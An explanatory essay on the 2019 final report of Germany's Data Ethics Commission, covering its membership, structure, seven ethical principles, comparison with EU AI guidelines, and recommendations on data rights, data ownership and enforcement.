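# The 2019 Final Report of Germany's Data Ethics Commission: Its Structure and Ethical Principles

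## Who wrote the report, and how is it put together?

The German federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), a panel of 16 experts, in July 2018 to advise it on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). The commission gave the government its final report, the Opinion (Gutachten), on 23 October 2019. The full text has 240 pages and contains 75 recommendations, by the count in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. An executive summary of about thirty pages includes all 75. An English translation of the full text was available by March 2020, according to a notice from the International Institute of Communications, *Germany opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020).

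Most of the recommendations concern law and its enforcement. The Commission bases them on seven ethical and legal principles and sorts them under two headings, data and algorithmic systems. It uses "algorithmic system" to mean a whole application, including the software, the data, the people involved and the procedures they follow.

### Mandate and members

The Data Ethics Commission originated in the coalition agreement of early 2018, in which the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised a commission that would, within a year, give government and parliament a framework for data policy, algorithms, AI and digital innovation. The parties wanted to speed up digital development at least as much as to restrain it. In the passage reprinted on the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* page, they expected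 that answering data ethics questions could "add impetus to the process of digital evolution" and help overcome social conflicts over data.

In June 2018 the two lead ministries, Interior and Justice, published the government's key questions (Leitfragen) under three headings: algorithm-based prediction and decision-making, AI, and data. The government appointed the members on 18 July and gave them one year to develop ethical benchmarks for protecting the individual, preserving social cohesion and promoting prosperity. They also had to propose regulatory options, meaning ways for the state to put the benchmarks into effect and supervise them. That request largely explains why the Opinion is much more a work of legal policy than of moral philosophy, although it contains no draft statutes.

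The choice of members fitted the task. One member was Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. She writes that, despite the commission's name, few members had thorough training in ethics, and lawyers outweighed the other disciplines. Her account was printed with *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020) in FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of a German computer scientists' association.

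The membership list in the Data Ethics Commission's executive summary supports her account. Five of the sixteen members were professors of law and two were professors of ethics. The co-spokespersons were Christiane Wendehorst, who teaches civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, who teaches medical ethics in Cologne. Besides Hansen, the members also included a theologian who works on the media, an AI researcher, a professor of software engineering, the founder of a data science company and an adviser from the European Commission's justice department.

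The remaining three seats belonged to institutions, which could send substitutes: the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. Andrea Voßhoff held the data protection seat until January 2019, when Ulrich Kelber succeeded her as commissioner.

Work began on 4 September 2018. The members, all unpaid, met in private for at least two days every month and held two public events, in February and May 2019. They also heard outside experts and exchanged views with other bodies, including the parliamentary inquiry into AI. In *Alle meine Daten*, a lecture at a university near Bonn twelve days after the handover, Kelber (2019) said the government's questions would have kept the panel busy for five to ten years. He described disagreements between supporters of free medical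 research and those who wanted to protect patient data, and between advocates of digital business and defenders of employees. Hansen adds that lawyers and computer scientists can mean quite different things by the same word, and that the one-year deadline left little time to identify such differences.

The commission's members quickly agreed on abstract statements but disagreed over the details. They therefore worked through concrete use cases under themes they had chosen together, and based the recommendations on what they could agree about those cases. After a retreat of several days in July 2019, all members adopted the recommendations by consensus.

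A government can't easily dismiss a text as one side's demands when the heads of both the industry and consumer federations accept it. But consensus also requires compromise, which may explain the number of recommendations that the government only "consider" or "examine" something. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how much each side gave up, since the meetings were closed and the two accounts above come from people who endorsed the result.

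### The order of the chapters

The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019) and Hansen's account in FIfF-Kommunikation together give the order of chapters in the full version of the Opinion. It begins with an introduction to the mandate, followed by chapters on ethical and legal principles, technical foundations and general governance. The next two chapters, on data and on algorithmic systems, are long and form the core of the Opinion, which is why it is often presented as a two-part report. The last chapter is a short argument for a "European path".

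In its chapter on principles, the Commission presents the seven as restatements of existing commitments. In its view, digital technology has not changed Germans' existing basic values, rights and freedoms, but it does require people to weigh them against each other afresh. Those values come from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Basic Law opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, as well as member states when they apply EU law.

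The governance chapter covers how to put such principles into effect. The Commission insists that ethical principles cannot replace legislation, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and an elected legislature has to make the central decisions. It also warns that rigid, over-detailed laws could slow German companies down. It therefore proposes "multi-level governance", which combines statutes with technical standards, self-regulation by industry, co-regulation (shared between industry and the state), the design of the technology itself, and education and research policy. The state promotes research and writes rules that are both effective and flexible. Companies also have duties, and Clifford Chance notes that the Commission discusses these under the label "corporate digital responsibility", which covers contributions to consumer protection, digital participation and a sustainable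 digital economy.

The executive summary divides its space differently from the full report. It has no technical chapter and reduces governance to a few paragraphs at the end of the principles, so data and algorithmic systems fill 19 of its pages.

The closing chapter sets the whole programme in the context of international competition. The Data Ethics Commission writes that Germany and Europe face competitors with very different values and models of society, and that European technology should stand out by its consistent alignment with European fundamental rights. It argues that the state can secure this only from a position of political and economic strength. The chapter therefore emphasises digital sovereignty, roughly the ability of Germany and Europe to set their own digital rules without depending too heavily on others. A country that loses this ability becomes "a rule taker rather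 than a rule maker", and foreign players or private corporations impose requirements on its citizens without democratic legitimacy. On this premise, the Commission treats sovereignty as a matter of ethical responsibility, along with some fairly ordinary industrial policy, such as keeping innovative firms from leaving Europe and reducing its reliance on foreign server capacity. The earlier chapters do not depend on this premise.

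### From three topics to two perspectives

The government asked about three topics, but the Data Ethics Commission answered under two headings because it combined the questions on AI with those on algorithm-based decisions. The Commission considered AI "merely one among many possible variants of an algorithmic system" and thought it raised much the same ethical and legal questions as the other variants.

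The introduction to the full version does define AI. In the passage that Clifford Chance reproduces, AI is an umbrella term for technologies that use digital methods, and potentially very large and varied data sets, to reach a result through complex processing that in a sense imitates human intelligence. That definition is a poor basis for a legal duty, because a person wrongly refused a loan by a simple hand-written formula is no better off than one wrongly refused by a neural network. Kelber defended the decision by arguing that public debate concentrates on AI and machine learning, but the ethical questions arise just as much with "classical" algorithms.

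In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen uses the example of a spam filter to explain why the Commission considers whole systems rather than algorithms alone. Most people do not understand how their spam filter works, but they can still reasonably use one because it can move suspect messages to a folder that they check now and then. This procedure makes up for what they do not know about the code. The Commission applied the same thinking to liability law in Recommendation 72, where it warned against limiting reform to narrowly defined features such as machine learning or AI.

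Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained that so wide a category puts every piece of software under suspicion. In its *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), a recommendation-by-recommendation reply, it objected that the Commission treats algorithms as risky in general, when the risk depends on where and how people use them. Kelber had already called a similar charge of blanket suspicion baffling. He has the stronger case on the choice of category, since the Commission wants no special rules for applications with negligible potential for harm. Where to draw the lines between the levels is a separate dispute.

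The report treats the remaining two topics, data and algorithmic systems, separately, even though nearly every algorithmic system runs on data. The data perspective covers where data come from and how processing them affects the people involved, such as the person the data describe or the owner of the device that produced them. Its typical question is what such a person may demand from whoever controls the data. Within this perspective, the Datenethikkommission's German summary uses terms from legal theory to distinguish "objective" requirements, which apply to anyone who handles data, from "subjective" rights, which one party can assert against another. The commission gives the rights more weight.

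The algorithms perspective concerns how a system works and how it affects people, regardless of whose data it uses. A warehouse robot trained entirely on machine measurements can injure a worker about whom it holds no data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on processing personal data, does not apply in that case because no personal data are involved. Conversely, a company can sell a customer's data to a third party without any algorithm making a decision about the customer.

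This is why the Data Ethics Commission describes the perspectives as two ethical discourses that complement and depend on each other, not as rival views or "two sides of the same coin". It expects them to lead to different laws. For data, it mainly wants to enforce, clarify and extend existing law, centred on the GDPR. For algorithmic systems, it proposes a new EU regulation, and in Recommendation 44 it asks the drafters to define the boundary between that regulation and the GDPR.

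The report's halves on data and algorithmic systems overlap. Profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, appears in Recommendation 3 as a use of data and in Recommendations 46 and 52 as a feature of algorithmic systems. Training data also belong to both halves. A reader has to search both to find everything the Commission recommends on such subjects.

### What the 75 recommendations cover

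The numbering follows the two perspectives, with recommendations 1 to 35 dealing with data and 36 to 75 with algorithmic systems.

| Half | Numbers | Subject | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1–15 | Standards for the use of personal data | 15 |
| Data | 16–23 | Better controlled access to personal data | 8 |
| Data | 24–35 | Access to non-personal data | 12 |
| Algorithmic systems | 36–44 | Regulation in proportion to risk | 9 |
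| Algorithmic systems | 45–54 | Instruments, such as labelling and risk assessments | 10 |
| Algorithmic systems | 55–64 | Institutions | 10 |
| Algorithmic systems | 65–67 | Media intermediaries, such as social networks | 3 |
| Algorithmic systems | 68–71 | Use by state bodies | 4 |
| Algorithmic systems | 72–75 | Liability | 4 |

The groups of recommendations on data follow the legal distinction between personal and non-personal data, which determines whether data protection law applies. Most of the groups on algorithmic systems correspond to parts of a regulatory scheme. The federal government does not have the power to carry out all 75 recommendations. Some concern the German states, and the proposed regulation on algorithmic systems would have to come from the EU.

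Only the recommendations on data and algorithmic systems are numbered; the proposals in the governance chapter are not. Hansen, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation, cites the governance proposals by page and the others by number. The Commission proposes that degree courses in computer science, software development and data science include basic classes on ethical and legal questions, and that further training cover statistics, methodology and the philosophy of science. It also says the wider public needs better information, and sees a role for journalists who investigate technology and hold its makers to account.

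To help developers consider ethics from the start, the Commission suggests tools, examples of good practice and open-source code components. Shared repositories could hold these components and their documentation, along with data sets, which are sometimes needed to test a system at all. The Commission thinks research funding can encourage work across disciplines and bring better solutions into practice. It also warns that participants in setting technical standards could deliberately write in security gaps or back doors to give themselves access later. The 75 numbered recommendations cover standards and research but leave out the proposals on university teaching.

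### Four lists of values

The Opinion also contains four separate lists of aims and principles, two of them with eight entries, and they are easy to mix up.

Eight guiding motifs open the executive summary and describe what inspired the members as they worked:

- human-centred and value-oriented design of technology
- digital skills and critical reflection
- stronger protection of freedom, self-determination and integrity
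- responsible use of data, compatible with the public good
- risk-adapted regulation and effective oversight of algorithmic systems
- democracy and social cohesion
- digital strategies in line with sustainability goals
- the digital sovereignty of Germany and Europe

This is a mixed collection of values, policies and one regulatory method, and the Commission derives nothing from it step by step.

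The Data Ethics Commission calls its seven ethical principles, which range from human dignity to sustainability, indispensable and socially accepted benchmarks for action. They apply to both halves of the report. The half on data adds six principles for handling data responsibly, including data quality and information security. The half on algorithmic systems adds eight requirements, including robustness and clear accountability.

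The report's other lists do not match its seven general principles one to one. Sustainability, for example, is a motif, a general principle and a requirement for algorithmic systems, but it is not among the six principles for data. Digital sovereignty is a motif and the main theme of the closing chapter, but it is not one of the seven principles. The requirements for algorithmic systems include it only as one of several social effects that designers must take into account. The most explicit link between the general principles and the detailed proposals is in Recommendation 37, where the commission asks the legislature to use the seven principles as the basis for its test of how much harm a system could do.

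## What do the seven ethical principles say, and what work do they do?

The Data Ethics Commission begins its chapter on principles by stating that humans are morally responsible for their actions, including the goals they pursue, the means they use and their reasons. A firm that lets software sort job applications has chosen a means, so it has to answer for the result, much as it would for the work of a recruiter it had hired. The Commission adds that society also shapes what people do, and that designers of technology should take this into account.

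It then says that technology should serve humans and not the reverse. The English summary calls this an "incontrovertible fact", although it is a demand. The Datenethikkommission's German wording, "gilt unverrückbar", is closer to "this is not negotiable". The executive summary's only arguments for the demand are that Germany's constitution rests on this view of human nature and that the view belongs to Europe's intellectual tradition.

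The Commission wants people to weigh old values afresh, for example because a chat stays on a server and may pass to a participant's heirs, whereas a telephone call used to vanish when the speakers hung up. The seven principles name what people have to weigh in such cases. Most of the principles have clear roots in German constitutional law, but the executive summary gives each only one or two sentences and cites no article or court judgment.

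### Dignity, self-determination and privacy

Human dignity comes first, as it does in the Basic Law, where Article 1 obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The Data Ethics Commission takes it to mean that every human being has unconditional value. This rules out both total digital monitoring of a person and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion.

The Data Ethics Commission's German text uses "Totalvermessung" (total measurement) where the English has "monitoring", and the German word fits the case law better. In a 1969 ruling on a compulsory household survey, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state would violate human dignity if it forced people to let it register and catalogue their whole personality. A complete enough profile can therefore violate dignity even if nobody is watching the person at the time. To address deception, Recommendation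 45 would require operators to label any system that people might mistake for a human in an ethically problematic way, even if the system could do little harm.

The Commission calls self-determination a fundamental expression of freedom and includes in it informational self-determination, which is people's right to decide, in principle, when others learn personal facts about them and how others use those facts. The Constitutional Court recognised this right on 15 December 1983, in a case about a planned West German census. Answers were to be compulsory, and many people threatened a boycott. The court accepted the census but struck down rules that would have let authorities correct local population registers with the answers and pass data on to other offices. It derived the right from Article 2 of the Basic Law, on the free development of personality, together with Article 1.

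The judges reasoned that no personal data is trivial any longer, because computers can combine scattered entries. They also feared that people who can't tell what others know about them will stop using their rights, for example by staying away from a demonstration. That damages democracy as well as the individual. Parliament may still restrict the right through a clear and proportionate statute if an overriding public interest requires it.

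"Digital self-determination" is the Commission's wider term. It includes the economic use of one's own data and control over non-personal data from one's own devices. In principle it extends to companies and, to some extent, to groups. A Paderborn professor of media, algorithms and society, whom the Science Media Center consulted, thought it very important to include non-personal data. Analysts can combine many data into new and distinctive characteristics, and the distinction between personal and non-personal data then no longer protects anyone. The executive summary names no particular threat to self-determination. In recommendation 12, which reflects the principle, the Commission asks the government to consider clarifying that a living will may also determine how others process a person's data once dementia has left them unable to consent.

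Because the Commission counts economic use as self-determination, it gives dignity a narrower role than some scholars would like. *Some Reflections on Dignity as an Alternative Legal Concept in Data Protection* observes that lawyers usually read dignity as supporting the self-determination of autonomous individuals, and argues for a different reading when companies turn personal data into commodities. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) goes further, treating personal data as "rights-laden emanations of the person". The Commission condemns many practices in the data trade and rejects ownership of data, but it does not hold that dignity forbids people to profit from data about themselves.

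Privacy, the third principle, protects freedom and the integrity of personal identity. The Commission identifies the threat as the wholesale collection and evaluation of data, even on the most intimate topics. Articles 1 and 2 of Germany's Basic Law also provide this protection, and Article 7 of the EU Charter expressly protects private life. In Recommendation 8, the Commission asks for new safeguards when a dead person's messages pass to the heirs.

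Privacy overlaps heavily with self-determination, and the two differ mainly when someone agrees to an intrusion. Drivers who choose an insurance policy that tracks their driving have exercised self-determination, but in Recommendation 7 the Commission still wants to stop insurers from processing data about the intimate areas of their customers' lives.

### Security, democracy, justice and sustainability

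The fourth principle is Sicherheit, a German word that means both safety and security. The Data Ethics Commission applies it to the protection of systems against attacks and misuse, to the safety of people who work with machines, and to the environment. It also includes "physical and emotional safety", so a care robot that never hurts a patient but regularly frightens one would not satisfy the principle. Article 2 of the Basic Law protects life and physical integrity, and Article 20a protects the natural foundations of life, but emotional safety has no such obvious basis there.

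The recommendations could make fuller use of this breadth. Recommendation 51 calls for minimum technical quality, including system security. Recommendation 49 lists what operators should examine in particular when they assess risks. The list includes bodily and personal integrity, but not emotional safety or the environment.

The Commission writes that digital technologies are of "systemic relevance" to democracy. They open new forms of political participation but also bring manipulation and radicalisation. The constitutional background is Article 20, which makes Germany a democracy, and Article 5, on freedom of expression and the media. Recommendation 66 builds directly on this background, since it holds that the legislature has a constitutional duty to protect pluralistic opinion from powerful online gatekeepers.

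The Commission treats justice and solidarity as a single principle, which covers the power that some accumulate through data and technology, as well as new forms of exclusion and discrimination. The Commission calls for fair access and fair distribution. Article 3 of the Basic Law guarantees equality before the law, and Article 20 makes Germany a social state, which owes its citizens a degree of social protection.

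In Recommendation 53, the Commission asks for protection against discrimination based on group characteristics that the law does not list. For instance, a lender might charge more to everyone on certain streets, and those residents often have no claim under existing equality law. Solidarity is clearest in the insurance proposal, which would cap the price difference between personalised and ordinary policies. This would keep people at low and high risk in roughly the same pool.

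Sustainability is the last of the seven principles and has the least content. Digital technologies "should contribute" to economic, ecological and social goals, and the Commission names no threat. Article 20a of the Basic Law, which refers to future generations, would have offered a legal basis. The closest recommendation, number 26 on a "sustainable" economic policy, is about keeping firms and infrastructure in Europe. None of the 75 recommendations deals with the electricity that computing consumes. A Stuttgart professor of media law told the Science Media Center that he had hoped for more concrete thinking on sustainability and had found it addressed only at the highest level of abstraction.

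Readers disagreed about how the Commission balanced individuals and society. A researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, writing in the same collection, praised it for protecting democracy and social cohesion as well as human rights and dignity. The Paderborn professor thought it focused on individuals and their rights and left several wider questions open. Both have a point, because the principles address society more than the recommendations do. Three of the seven principles concern society as a whole, but almost all the risks listed in Recommendation 49, from privacy to property, are risks to individuals. The Commission does count harm to society when it grades a system's potential for harm.

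### Ethics and law

In its German text, the Datenethikkommission summarizes the relation between law and ethics as "Ethik geht nicht im Recht auf", roughly, law does not absorb ethics. Some ethically relevant matters should not be regulated by law. Conversely, some legal rules exist for purely pragmatic reasons, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Law must still meet ethical standards and take possible ethical consequences into account.

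The Commission insists on legislation and wants parliament to make the central decisions on fundamental rights. This follows an established doctrine of the Constitutional Court, under which parliament must settle essential questions itself and may not leave them to the executive. An expert panel has even less standing than the executive to settle them. The Commission also favours regulation for a practical reason, because it gives citizens, companies and institutions grounds to trust that ethical principles will guide the changes in their society.

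This was a pointed position in 2019, because companies and organisations were publishing many ethics codes. Veronika Thiel, who searched for such codes on behalf of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, writes in FIfF-Kommunikation that she had found 109 from 95 bodies by October of that year. She looked for instructions on putting them into practice, such as who checks compliance and what follows from a breach, and concluded that there was much talk and little action. The seven German principles alone would fail her test, because the Commission covers supervision and sanctions in its recommendations instead.

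A year earlier, the emphasis at EU level had been different. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had set up an Ethics Advisory Group. The preface to the group's report, *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), stresses that data protection authorities now face "ethical questions that legal analysis alone cannot address". This is compatible with the German panel's view that ethics needs law, but the two positions lead a government to different priorities. The German panel was chiefly worried that talk of ethics would replace legislation.

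Ethical advice can also duplicate the law. *When Ethics demands the already Present* compares ethicists' conclusions on digital contact tracing with those of data protection analysis, and suggests how ethics could better use its own perspective where data protection thinking already exists. The German principles are open to a similar criticism because they largely restate constitutional values. The Commission partly concedes this when it says existing law already provides many tools against ethically indefensible uses of data.

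### Three cases

In Recommendation 73, the Data Ethics Commission rejects the "electronic person", a legal status under which highly autonomous systems would themselves be liable for damage. The European Parliament had asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. The Data Ethics Commission gives two replies, depending on what supporters intend.

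If supporters of legal personhood for robots think that humans and machines are equivalent, the idea is ethically indefensible. The principles rule it out because dignity belongs to human beings, and humans cannot hand responsibility for the means they use to a device. But most legal persons have nothing to do with dignity. A limited company can own property and owe damages, and no one takes it for a human. The Commission therefore makes a practical objection to supporters who only want a new type of company, arguing that the scheme would solve none of the relevant problems. A robot can pay damages only if somebody has first given it money or insurance, and the law could just as well require the operator to carry the insurance. Someone who disagreed about the practical benefits could accept all seven principles and still support this version of the scheme.

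The conflict over open government data is harder to settle. The Commission supports publishing state-held data and sees "enormous potential" in it. Advocates of open data want it "open by default" and "open for all purposes", whereas data protection law requires privacy by default. Self-determination and privacy weigh against openness, while several of the other principles support it, since published data can help citizens scrutinise the state and give small firms access to information that large ones already have.

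In Recommendation 31 the Commission decides that, in cases of doubt, the state's duty to protect people and companies who entrusted it with their data should prevail, because they often had no choice, as with tax information. This answer depends on compulsion, which gives self-determination more weight than it would have for data that people hand over freely, and no ranking of the principles would produce it. The argument is close to the census judgment, in which the court required the legislature to define the purpose of compulsory data collection precisely. The Commission's answer is a presumption, and people can still disagree about what counts as doubt. Weather records raise no doubt and tax returns should clearly stay closed, but an official with a register of the energy consumption of individual buildings would still have to decide.

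Recommendation 71 concerns technology that enforces the law automatically and completely, perhaps by making violations impossible. The Commission says that there is no general right to break rules, but that "total" enforcement still raises ethical concerns. It therefore asks that, as a general rule, a human should be able to override the system in a specific case. For instance, a driver taking an injured passenger to hospital might need to override a car that prevents speeding.

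The Stuttgart professor told the Science Media Center that the Commission should have argued for its opening statement in detail and supported it with evidence. He is right that the executive summary gives no reasons. The omission matters because the Commission's own premise suggests a counterargument. If people are responsible for their actions, leaving them able to choose to obey has some value. This does not give them a right to disobey, but it would explain what is wrong with total enforcement, even of a good rule.

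None of the seven principles decides this case. The Commission relies instead on proportionality, the constitutional test of whether a measure is suitable for its aim, goes no further than necessary and is reasonable given the harm it prevents. Automatic blocking may be proportionate when a car is about to hit a pedestrian but disproportionate when a car has been parked ten minutes too long.

### Are the principles too abstract?

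Critics of ethical principles in general say that everyone can agree on them because they settle nothing. Marit Hansen, a member of the panel, lends this some support in FIfF-Kommunikation, where she describes the members' quick agreement on abstract statements as typical of debates about ethical principles. The seven principles are also unranked, so someone who must choose between privacy and democratic openness learns only that both are "indispensable". The three cases support the criticism, since a principle alone settled only half of one of them.

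The Paderborn professor gave the best reply, telling the Science Media Center that the Commission mainly proposes a sensible framework for weighing interests rather than weighing them itself. He pointed to decisions that shape every later trade-off, such as the refusal to treat data as property or as payment for a service. A government that accepts these decisions can no longer argue that a customer "sold" the data and therefore has no grounds for complaint. Kelber likewise stressed that the panel had made concrete recommendations as well as affirming the abstract importance of informational self-determination. Hansen says the Opinion was never meant as a textbook or monograph, and that others now have to make its proposals more specific.

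German constitutional law also supplies part of the missing ranking. Parliament may limit most fundamental rights by statute if the limits are proportionate, but it may not limit human dignity, and Article 79 of the Basic Law prohibits constitutional amendments that affect the principle in Article 1. When dignity is at stake, it is therefore not weighed against other interests. For this reason, courts reserve it for grave violations. Most disputes about data are less serious, and in these the principles serve as a checklist of considerations to weigh under the proportionality test.

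Stating values explicitly is also useful. Eke and Stahl (2024), in *Ethics in the Governance of Data and Digital Technology*, start from the observation that it is not obvious whether, or how, ethics explicitly enters EU data policymaking. The German panel at least stated its values before its proposals, so a reader can notice that sustainability hardly affects those proposals. The objection succeeds against the list on its own but is much weaker against the Opinion as a whole, where the Commission does take sides, as with open data, though usually for reasons that are not in the list.

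### The EU expert group's four principles

In April 2019, six months before the Opinion, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which name four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to learn what an AI system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision about them.

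The German list adds dignity, privacy, democracy and sustainability as principles in their own right, and joins solidarity to justice. It differs less from the EU guidelines than a comparison of the principles alone would suggest. *A Framework for a Data Interest Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the EU guidelines also build on European fundamental rights and emphasise the autonomy and dignity of the individual. The EU expert group includes dignity and democracy among the rights from which it derives its four principles, and privacy and environmental well-being among its seven practical requirements. Its idea of harm already covers mental integrity and the natural environment, so the broad German notion of security had a recent precedent.

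The seven German principles omit explicability. The Data Ethics Commission asks for transparent and explainable systems only in its separate requirements for algorithmic systems. This placement is defensible, since people mostly want an explanation to protect something else, such as the chance to challenge a refused loan.

The expert group is more open than the Data Ethics Commission about conflicts between principles. Its guidelines acknowledge that principles can clash, as when predictive policing prevents crime through surveillance that restricts liberty, and say that some rights, including dignity, must never be balanced against other considerations. The Commission is more ambitious about law. It wanted its principles to inform binding rules, whereas the expert group wrote voluntary guidance and largely left legal compliance aside.

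## What does the half on data recommend, and what came of it?

The half on data opens with six principles for anyone who collects, processes or passes on data. In the executive summary, the Data Ethics Commission lists them as follows:

- foresighted responsibility, which means considering how effects may add up, how technology may develop and who may hold the data later
- respect for the rights of everyone who helped to generate the data
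- use and sharing of data for the public good
- data quality that fits the purpose
- information security that matches the risk
- interest-oriented transparency, which means that those who control data can account for what they do with them

Sharing for the public good is the principle most likely to conflict with the others. The Commission bases it on the fact that many people can use the same data at once without depleting them. Kelber said in his lecture that the Commission thought not using data could also be unethical. For example, a hospital that doesn't allow its records to be studied may miss a drug's dangerous side effect. Recommendations 1 to 15 mostly restrict the use of data, and 16 to 35 mostly widen it.

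### Data rights

A data right is a claim against the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The Commission names four kinds: claims that the controller stop using data (or even erase them), correct them, give access to them or, rarely, pay out a share of the profits. The GDPR already gives people important claims of this kind over data about themselves, but the Commission's category also includes non-personal data and the claims of companies.

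Whether someone has such a right, and in what form, depends on five factors: how much they contributed to generating the data, how strong their interest is, what conflicting interests others have, what the general public needs, and how power is distributed between the parties.

The scheme comes from a joint project of the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two bodies that draft model rules. Weise, Thomas and colleagues write in *Guide to the ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) that the Commission adopted the project's approach to jointly generated data "in its entirety". Christiane Wendehorst, the Commission's co-spokesperson, co-wrote the guide.

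The threshold differs for each kind of claim. A demand to correct data needs little justification, since accurate data benefit everyone. Weise and colleagues allow a claim to a share of the profits only if the claimant made a unique contribution or an extraordinary investment, and further conditions are met.

The executive summary contains no worked case, so this example is invented. A farmer leases a combine harvester whose sensors record engine temperatures and the grain yield and moisture across each field, and send all the data to the manufacturer. The farmer wants the records so that an independent adviser can plan next year's fertiliser. The manufacturer, which sells similar advice, refuses to share them.

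The farmer grew the crop and drove the machine, while the manufacturer designed the sensors and pays for the servers, so both contributed to the data. The farmer contributed more to the yield data than to the engine data. The farmer also has a strong interest in the records because they would help to run the farm. An interest in reselling them would be weaker.

On the other side, engine data might reveal trade secrets, and the records might show when a hired driver took breaks. The manufacturer's wish to keep out rival advisers deserves little weight. Weise and colleagues reach the same view about a carmaker that withholds tyre data from its supplier because the carmaker may want to make tyres itself.

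The public benefits from competition between advisers. The manufacturer writes the contract, which gives it power over the farmer. *Competition Problems and Governance of Non-personal Agricultural Machine Data* (Atik and Martens, 2021) finds that farmers have little bargaining power, partly because one farm's data has little value.

On balance, the farmer should receive the yield and moisture data without the driver's details, perhaps for a fee that covers the cost. The engine data can stay with the manufacturer, and nothing here justifies giving the farmer a share of its profits. But the factors have no fixed weights, so a company can't be sure in advance what it will have to hand over or at what price. A judge more impressed by the manufacturer's investment, for example, might set a higher fee.

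A claim to make someone stop using data is harder to establish. Weise and colleagues imagine a tractor maker that feeds a farm's soil data into a database for people who want to buy farmland. The farm can object if this use is likely to cause it significant harm, if it supplied the data for a purpose incompatible with this use, and if nobody could have expected it to supply the data had it foreseen the harm.

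In Recommendation 29, the Commission proposes amending Section 311 of the German Civil Code rather than writing the five factors directly into a statute. Section 311 covers duties that can arise before a contract exists. The amendment would normally let someone who helped generate data in a supply chain require the controller to negotiate about fair and efficient access, so the farmer could require a negotiation but would not be guaranteed the file. The Commission also suggests considering stronger steps, such as a blacklist of unfair terms between businesses, default rules for data contracts and access rights for particular sectors.

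### Neither property nor payment

In recommendations 5 and 27, the Commission rejects "data ownership", an exclusive right like owning a car or a patent. The executive summary gives little argument beyond stating that such a right would solve none of the current problems and would create new ones. With the harvester, for example, the farmer, the manufacturer and the leasing company could each claim to own the data, and whoever won could shut out the others, even though all of them could use it at the same time.

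The Commission also rejects giving individuals rights over their data similar to copyright. Collecting societies might have managed these rights, as they do for musicians. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry association, agreed on both points.

Ownership of data would have one advantage, because an owner can take action against strangers, whereas a contract normally binds only the people who signed it. Instead of ownership, the Commission proposes giving contractual limits on data a restricted effect on third parties, similar to that in trade secret law. Suppose a tractor maker sells data to a fertiliser company for product research only, and the company resells the data without that limit. Under the rule Weise and colleagues describe, the second buyer acts wrongfully if it knew, or should have known, that the seller was breaking its duty, but not otherwise.

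In Recommendation 6, the Commission opposes calling data the "counter-performance", or payment, for "free" online services, although it admits that the term has helped raise public awareness. The executive summary doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is that under the GDPR people can withdraw their consent to data processing at any time, whereas a seller expects to keep a payment. The Commission asks instead that consumers have a reasonable alternative to releasing their data for commercial use, such as a paid version.

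Bitkom said that requiring a paid version would interfere disproportionately with the freedom to run a business, and predicted that the state would end up regulating prices. Its most serious objection was that some people could not afford the version that collects less data. A paid option is also in tension with the refusal to treat data as payment, since its price gives users a rough idea of what their data are worth.

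The dispute took on practical importance in 2023, when Meta introduced paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission fined the company in 2025 because users who did not pay could not choose an equivalent service that used less of their data.

### Misuse and weak enforcement

Recommendation 1 calls for measures against ethically indefensible uses of data. The Commission's examples include total surveillance, profiling that threatens personal integrity, addictive design, "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure users into choices), election manipulation and many forms of trade in personal data.

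Existing law offers ways to stop much of this, but in recommendation 2 the Commission complains of an "enforcement gap", particularly with the market giants. It wants clearer and sometimes stricter law, including blacklists of unfair contract terms, new grounds for claiming damages, and detailed rules on profiling, scoring and data trading. Kelber mentioned a right to a "digital fresh start", under which people could have their profiles deleted, for instance when they come of age.

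In Recommendation 4, the Commission calls for far more staff and equipment for the data protection authorities. Germany has a federal authority and separate state authorities, which supervise most private companies. The Commission wants them to coordinate more formally and, if that fails, the government to consider a single federal authority for the private sector. Hansen, who headed a state authority, accepted this along with all the other members, which may help explain the cautious wording.

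BfDI's *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from the federal commissioner's office, welcomed the Opinion on the day it appeared. The office praised the call for more transparency and hoped that the government would adopt the findings as guiding principles. According to the release, Kelber, who ran the office at the time, was a member of the panel, so his approval was not independent. His office was also an obvious candidate for the central role.

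Bitkom also supported better resources for the authorities, especially for advising companies. It opposed most of the new rules, arguing that competition law should deal with powerful companies and that the Commission had not shown gaps elsewhere. It cited a survey in which 95 per cent of companies said they could not fully implement the GDPR. This finding is a good reason to make the rules clearer, but it does not refute the complaint that the authorities rarely use existing powers against the largest firms.

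Under the Commission's recommendation 7, insurers that price policies individually would have to show a clear causal relationship between the data and the risk. Hard braking might qualify, but a taste in music would not, even if it happened to correlate with accidents. The Commission leaves open the percentage by which individual prices could differ from ordinary ones.

Recommendations 8 to 15 deal with particular groups and products:

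- After a death, online services would have new duties to protect the person's messages. Bitkom suggested a certificate of inheritance for digital matters.
- Employers and unions would work towards a common position on a law about employees' data.
- Patients would get an electronic health record and better means of controlling their data.
- Default settings would protect children without encouraging parents to monitor them excessively.
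- Care workers would get clearer guidelines on the data of the people they look after.
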